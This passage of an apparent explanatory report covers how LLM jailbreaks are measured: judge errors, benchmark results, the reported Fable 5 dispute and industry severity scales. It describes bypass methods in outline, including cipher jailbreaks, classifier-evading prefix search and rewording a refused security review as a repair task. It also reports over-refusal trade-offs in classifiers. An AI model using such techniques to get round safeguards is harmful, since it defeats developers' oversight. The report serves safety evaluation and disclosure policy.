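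Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false positives, and the study found this problem with Best-of-N in particular. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. With 10,000 replies, a false success is almost certain. A person should therefore read the flagged reply before anyone reports it as a success.

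Other studies have found that judges can either overcount or undercount harmful replies. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard marked many harmless replies as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer of these mistakes, but its labels agreed poorly with people's on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 missed more of the subtle cases, such as persuasive misinformation, than Qwen2.5 did. The study still used GPT-4.1 as its main judge to avoid having a Qwen model judge other Qwen models.

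An attack success rate depends on the threshold for counting a reply as harmful, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers partial help with significant caveats, so raising the threshold one level would have lowered every success rate that included such replies. The labellers were also told to judge whether the model complied, even if its instructions would not have worked. Measuring how serious the help is requires a separate scale, and testing whether it is correct requires a different kind of experiment.

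### Is a jailbroken reply any use?

Testing whether harmful instructions work is difficult and often dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems so that the model's existing safeguards would make it refuse, for example by replacing ordinary objects with bombs. They also made versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless things, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing wrong answers.

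They then applied eight attacks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The tax varied widely. On school maths problems, one Llama 3.1 model had an accuracy of about 94% and lost 91% of it under PAIR. It lost very little under an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy it preserved. The tax was no lower for larger Llama models.

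These results offered defenders some comfort, since an attacker who got past the safeguards might still receive bad advice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found much less reason for comfort in newer models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or expert testing organisations. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

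Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, using its maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the nineteen jailbreaks that disguised the question with a cipher, because the more capable models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

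The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues measured their largest performance losses with PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the question and may garble it. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and ciphers, so they did not show that rewriting no longer hurts performance. But they applied the same attacks to weaker and stronger models, so their evidence that more capable models lose less performance is fairly convincing, at least within the Claude family.

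Most of the 28 jailbreaks cannot get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The important exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box search for text that makes the classifier allow a question when placed before it. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With this jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy on the harmless questions. The researchers had to assume that the loss would be similar on harmful questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task in which the model worked as an agent, some of the other jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%, so the loss may persist in more complicated work. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

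### AILuminate: the same models with and without attack

A success rate under attack is hard to interpret without knowing how the model behaves when it isn't attacked. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures both. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, which sent 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight models. A program then rewrote every prompt with each of a set of known attack tactics, and the same judge assessed the replies to the original and rewritten prompts. The benchmark's main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe replies to the original prompts minus the share under attack.

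MLCommons reports that, on average, 79.9% of replies were safe on ordinary prompts and 60.1% were safe under attack. All 39 models scored lower under attack. The benchmark converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Thirty-five models dropped by one or two grades, and the other four stayed in the same grade.

The judge is the weakest part of the design. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 labelled items to which they had applied the attack tactics. One candidate missed 84.8% of harmful replies, and another wrongly flagged 75.9% of safe ones. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. They considered this good enough for a draft but not for a finished benchmark.

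Those error rates make the gap hard to interpret. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe replies would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail 29.7% of the time. Yet the models appeared to fail only 20.1% of the time on ordinary prompts, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies there than on the labelled items. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge getting worse under attack. If its error rates on the labelled items held for the whole attack test, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues would reduce the failure rate under attack from 39.9% to about 19%, though this correction is rough.

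The result also depends on which attacks are included. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, although the two strongest did a lot of damage and the weakest did almost none. Adding weak tactics would therefore shrink the gap without making any model safer, and a real attacker would use the strong ones. For version 0.7, MLCommons (2026) classified single-turn attacks by how they work, with explicit rules for each category, partly so that outsiders could check what a benchmark covers. Goel and colleagues say their grades are not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

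### FORTRESS: harmful and harmless pairs

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) therefore pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, it pairs a question about how a famous 1950 robbery could succeed against modern security with a question about only the robbery's history. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crimes such as fraud.

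Each harmful prompt also has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three language models from different companies answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes". This avoids a single threshold for success, but a score of 50 could mean that half the replies got "yes" on every question and the rest got none, or that every reply got "yes" on half its questions.

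Specific questions seem to make judging easier. The panel caught 93.9% of what people had marked as harmful, and 92.0% of its flags were correct. Knight and colleagues tested 26 models, all now old, and four of them illustrate the trade-off.

| Model | Risk score, 0 to 100 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
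| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. On the harmful prompts alone, it would look clearly better than o1, but many customers would probably prefer o1. Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for an attacker who chooses the most helpful model for each prompt. It was 89.0, higher than for any single model.

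### How published tests age

Publishing test prompts lets other researchers check the results, but it also lets developers train on them, either on purpose or by accident when the prompts turn up in text collected from the web. A model can then learn to refuse the published prompts without getting much better at resisting new ones. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 refused every prompt that used one famous role-play template, which looks like an example of this.

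One remedy is to keep some of the test secret. Knight and colleagues published their 500 pairs but held back a private set. MLCommons has a hidden set of ordinary prompts, although version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark took its prompts from the practice set, which developers can use. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret and will not name the papers they came from. However, it privately describes the attacks to the owners of the models it tests so that they can fix the weaknesses. This is responsible, but it also gives developers what they would need to train for the test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are any good.

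Tests can also become outdated without anyone training on them. Experts wrote the FORTRESS prompts in March and April 2025 by probing current models and finding what worked. A newer model may do better only because its weaknesses are different. Knight and colleagues tried to make the test fair by developing the prompts against models from several companies. Open models not used in development showed broadly similar patterns, which is some evidence that the test is fair between companies, but it doesn't show that the prompts will be equally hard for later models.

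Old tests are still useful for finding bad systems, because a model that fails on a well-known prompt has still failed. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Replacing the prompts makes the test harder again, but the results can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs the new prompts on the old models. This is often impossible with commercial systems, because companies frequently withdraw old versions, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes.

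## How serious is a given jailbreak?

Two attacks with the same success rate can enable very different amounts of harm. One might get a model to point out a well-known software flaw, and the other to plan an attack on a power grid. In June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed way to express that difference, and two of Anthropic's models went offline because of a disagreement over a single jailbreak.

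### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. The fear was that a jailbreak might get past them and let the public use Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5.

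Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also called senior officials. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jassy told them the researchers had obtained "information that could be used in cyberattacks".

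On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but gave no details of the threat. A letter that evening imposed export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

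The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from what officials told reporters. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic had declined a White House request to patch or withdraw Fable 5. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials were annoyed that Anthropic had launched without waiting for a planned government clearinghouse to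 review the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not exposed any capability unique to its model. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

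Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The most detailed account came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and seems to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her description. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have triggered an export control.

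This is good evidence about what Amazon's technique got the model to do, but weaker evidence about what a similar rewording might have got it to do on a more dangerous task. Officials who learned of a bypass within days of the launch could reasonably have wondered whether many more would follow.

Anthropic responded with the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects any information that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

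The fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, its customers now put up with more false alarms so that the company can block something that was hardly dangerous.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's case depends on what it calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose. Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and a classifier makes mistakes near the point where they become dangerous, so Anthropic sets it to start blocking well before that point. Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

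In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, with some false alarms |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
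| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block, until it can check who is asking |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and a little of the benign one. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which it usually considers low to moderate in severity.

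Suppose the publisher of the detective novel tries to prevent leaks by telling its chatbot to refuse every question about the last chapter. A reader who gets the chatbot to describe the weather in that chapter has found a minor jailbreak. A reader who gets it to name the murderer has found a narrow but harmful jailbreak, and a trick that extracts any secret in the book is a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, as minor. Universal jailbreaks are more common than this might suggest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

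A wide margin increases the number of possible jailbreaks because it gives attackers more harmless things to unlock, so a count of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of a model's safety. The margin also hinders honest users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that after a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier passed the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback in biology, where it knew that Fable 5 would turn away many legitimate researchers.

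People also disagree about whether getting into the margin counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher published an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The minor jailbreaks in Anthropic's later classification would not meet that standard, but grading jailbreaks by severity avoids the disagreement.

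### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It had been working on the scale with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level represents a jailbreak several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

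- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, requires expert-level output, or a large boost to experts, with severe consequences. If only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
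- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns expertise in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, can score 0.

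Assessors start with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. They might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak is more serious when combined with another, or a single output is alarming enough to require a response.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been substantial. Even if the jailbreak found nothing else and so scored 0 for breadth, assessors could have raised the level, because Anthropic counts a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

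If someone used a jailbreak to get the same result today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique worked the first time and anyone could find it online. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker gains much less today.

The same rule would have mattered in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique gave little or no capability gain and probably belonged at CJS-0. An official who disagreed would have had to show either that the tests were wrong or that comparison with other models was the wrong standard. That would have been a more useful argument than one about whether Fable 5 had been "jailbroken". However, the scale builds in the standard Anthropic was already defending.

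### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows.

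| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
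| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

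The Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's, but the top of the capability scale differs. Anthropic reserves its highest score for help that would matter to an expert, while the Forum gives its highest score to a jailbreak that restores roughly what the model could do without safeguards. The Forum's top score therefore depends more on how completely the safeguards failed.

### 0DIN's formula

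0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, takes a more mechanical approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, M is the share of tested models that are vulnerable, and R is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works. F is the average quality of the replies, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average reply quality of 0.8, scores 6.95.

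The formula gives higher scores to techniques that work on more models. A technique that completely defeated one company's best model, on every subject and with perfect replies, but worked on no other model would score only 6.65 in the same test. If that model were the most capable in the world, most governments would probably worry more about this technique than about the one in 0DIN's example.

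The formula also doesn't account for what attackers can get elsewhere. One of 0DIN's five standard tests measures how much of the first chapter of a Harry Potter book the model will reproduce, though an attacker could get the text more easily from a library. 0DIN roughly accounts for weak targets by rejecting techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, which it considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

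In exchange, the formula requires much less judgement. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring modules that each rate the prohibited content in a reply from 0 to 100. Two researchers who ran the same tests should get similar scores, but the score still depends on which models they test. 0DIN now counts up to 31 models, and if the technique in its example worked on seven of 31 instead of seven of ten, the score would fall from 6.95 to 6.24.

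### What a severity score leaves out

All three systems borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber argues that they often misused it by treating severity as risk. Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw but may exploit a moderate one every day. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

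Security researchers responded with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. The "likelihood" half of the Forum's framework does not estimate such a probability. A technique that anyone can look up gets a 3 for ease of discovery, but a developer can't tell from that score whether ten or ten thousand people will use it.

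Even a jailbreak equivalent of EPSS would cover only known techniques. If researchers reported a hundred jailbreaks of a model and all were rated low, the next could still be critical. The ratings don't measure how many jailbreaks remain or how hard anyone has looked for them, so they can't put an upper limit on risk.

The drafters want the score to help developers decide which reports to deal with first, and it doesn't need to be a probability to do that. They also want companies and governments to mean the same thing by "serious". Anthropic admits that any scoring method will be imperfect but thinks a shared approximate rating is still worth having. It promises to start work on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

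A technique's score also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's infrastructure. Organisations would have to adjust the score themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so for CVSS.

### The moving baseline

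To measure the extra harm a jailbreak allows, it makes sense to compare it with existing tools. Blocking a request does little good when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and for many cyber requests they probably can. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested a range of models with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model's replies broke the test's rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. An open model that answers more readily may still give worse help, so these figures only partly measure the help already available to attackers.

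The drawback is that a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the safeguards haven't improved. A developer could report fewer severe jailbreaks every year only because attackers had better alternatives. Ratings from 2026 and 2028 won't be comparable unless someone rescores the old jailbreaks.

The baseline can also become circular. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month and one technique jailbreaks them all. Each company could say the jailbreak of its own model added nothing, because attackers could get the same help from the other two. All three jailbreaks would score zero, although attackers could now do something that nobody could do a month earlier.

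One solution is to compare a jailbreak only with what attackers can get without a jailbreak. Anthropic used this stricter comparison in its June 12 statement, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, when it said that other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration with no bypass. The Forum replies more generally that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless. Developers should still handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

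### Who does the scoring?

The companies that drafted these frameworks also make the models whose jailbreaks they will rate. Resilient Cyber expects this to raise the same doubts about credibility as when software vendors score their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and in its experience the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

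Anthropic's rule that assessors can raise a level but never lower it offers some protection. Assessors can still score a jailbreak too low in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. The capability gain score also requires the most judgement, since someone has to decide which existing tools to compare the model with and how hard to try with them.

The companies have published their drafts and asked for criticism. Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale as a start, but would add a right of appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics.

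Resilient Cyber would rather see a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, run the system. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and the author discloses being a founding member. Other founding members work at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which suggests it would be hard to find enough expertise entirely outside the rated companies.

A severity scale is also of little use if nobody can report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements keep researchers from publishing dangerous material outright, but they can also stop them from discussing a jailbreak after the company has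 fixed it, and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers users to report bad replies through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and that Google's forms have no place to describe a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

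After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. It pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum can also warn each other directly under an agreement they signed in March 2025, which *FMF Information Sharing* describes as covering jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities.

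Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned and coordinating their publication. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though AI companies can still ignore the reports.

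## How does risk grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, so a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker. Developers cannot practically test a system as many times as the public will attack it. They can make hundreds or thousands of attempts, fit a curve to the results and estimate what would happen with many more. The estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

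### Repeating one request

Suppose that each attempt to get the murderer's name out of the detective-novel chatbot succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so earlier failures make no difference to the next attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

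If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and more than 99.99% within 10,000. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off near 100%. It levels off because the chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially, with each additional attempt multiplying it by 0.999.

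If the publisher cuts p to a tenth of its old value, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The extra attempts may take little effort when a program submits them.

### When some requests are harder than others

The formula holds for one request with one fixed p. A test set contains many requests, and some are much harder to unlock than others. When Hughes and colleagues ran their random-variation attack on 159 requests, the share that had not yet fallen shrank much more slowly than exponentially. It roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining share by the same number. (They plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the remaining share once most requests have fallen.)

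Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reexamined the data and found that, for each individual request, the chance that every attempt fails did fall exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average across requests fell more slowly because the easy requests succeed first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

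To calculate the effect, suppose that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. The average p is a/(a + b). When a is smaller, more requests have a p close to zero and are very hard to unlock.

The share still unbroken after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over all requests. The Beta curve is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), so multiplying it by (1 − p)^n simply replaces b with b + n. This gives an exact answer:

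unbroken share = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. For large n, the ratio falls roughly as the power law n^(−a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 50, the average request has a p of about 1%. The table compares this set, in which p varies, with one in which every request has that average p.

| Attempts per request | Broken if every p is the same | Broken if p varies |
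|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78.2% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93.0% |

A tester who made one attempt at each request could not tell the two sets of requests apart. After ten attempts per request, the difference is still small. After 1,000, nearly every request in one set has succeeded at least once, while more than a fifth of those in the other have never succeeded.

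That is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that the attacker wants a particular answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also covers an attacker who picks a new request at random each time and is happy with any success. For this attacker, the variation between requests makes no difference, and the first formula applies with the average p. In the example, 1,000 attempts at a single randomly chosen request have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, while 1,000 attempts, each at a new random request, have a chance of more than 99.99%. A company worried about embarrassing screenshots faces something like the second attacker, while one worried about instructions for a specific weapon faces the first.

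Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(a−1). After many attempts, the shape of the curve therefore depends only on the hardest requests. This also explains an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, where the curve for the small model Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

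### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

The most common way to forecast is to plot success rate against attempts on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this works badly when data are scarce and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. One reason is that ordinary line-fitting assumes the points are independent and equally noisy, but these points all come from the same attempts and some are noisier than others.

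A deeper problem is that the early part of a curve may not resemble the rest. Kazdan and colleagues consider a case where the share of requests still unbroken is the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. For example, let the share after k attempts be 1/k + 0.01/k^0.1. At k = 10 the first term supplies over 90% of the total, and a line fitted there would predict that one request in a million remains unbroken after a million attempts. The second term keeps the true figure near one in 400. The forecast exaggerates the danger here, but the tester cannot tell this from the early data.

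Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. They also make more of their attempts on the requests with the fewest successes so far, since the exact success probability p of an easy request hardly affects the forecast. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods on sets of maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests.

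SABER, the method of Feng and colleagues, applies the same idea specifically to jailbreaks. It has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the a and b that make those counts most likely. This step allows for luck: a request with no successes in 100 attempts might have a p of zero or of 0.5%.
3. Extend the curve from the last measured point, using the power law.

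The preferred version of the third step is

forecast success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^a

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and a is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.316, or about 87%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues had used, with every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 real attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used SABER to forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simple baseline, which treats the success rate observed on each request as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points. The baseline does badly because it treats a request as permanently safe if all 100 attempts fail.

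These are the results for one of the targets, GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge throughout. The first-attempt rates come from the fitted curves.

| Attack | Fitted a | First attempt | 1,000 attempts, true | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack endings | 0.16 | 27% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random variation | 0.37 | 15% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
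| Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests | 0.99 | 20% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

ADV-LLM looks like the most dangerous attack to anyone who tests each request once. Random variation overtakes it by the fifteenth attempt. A ranking of attacks, or of models, is therefore only valid for the number of attempts at which someone measured it. The table also shows that a larger a means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their own formula contradicts it.)

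The average error is low partly because of the choice of cases. In six of the 12 combinations the true rate was above 97%, so the curve had almost flattened out and no forecast could be more than 3 points too high. On the other six, the average error was about 2.5 points. The worst miss was 6 points, when SABER forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, which left only 11.4% of requests protected instead of the forecast 17.5%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations.

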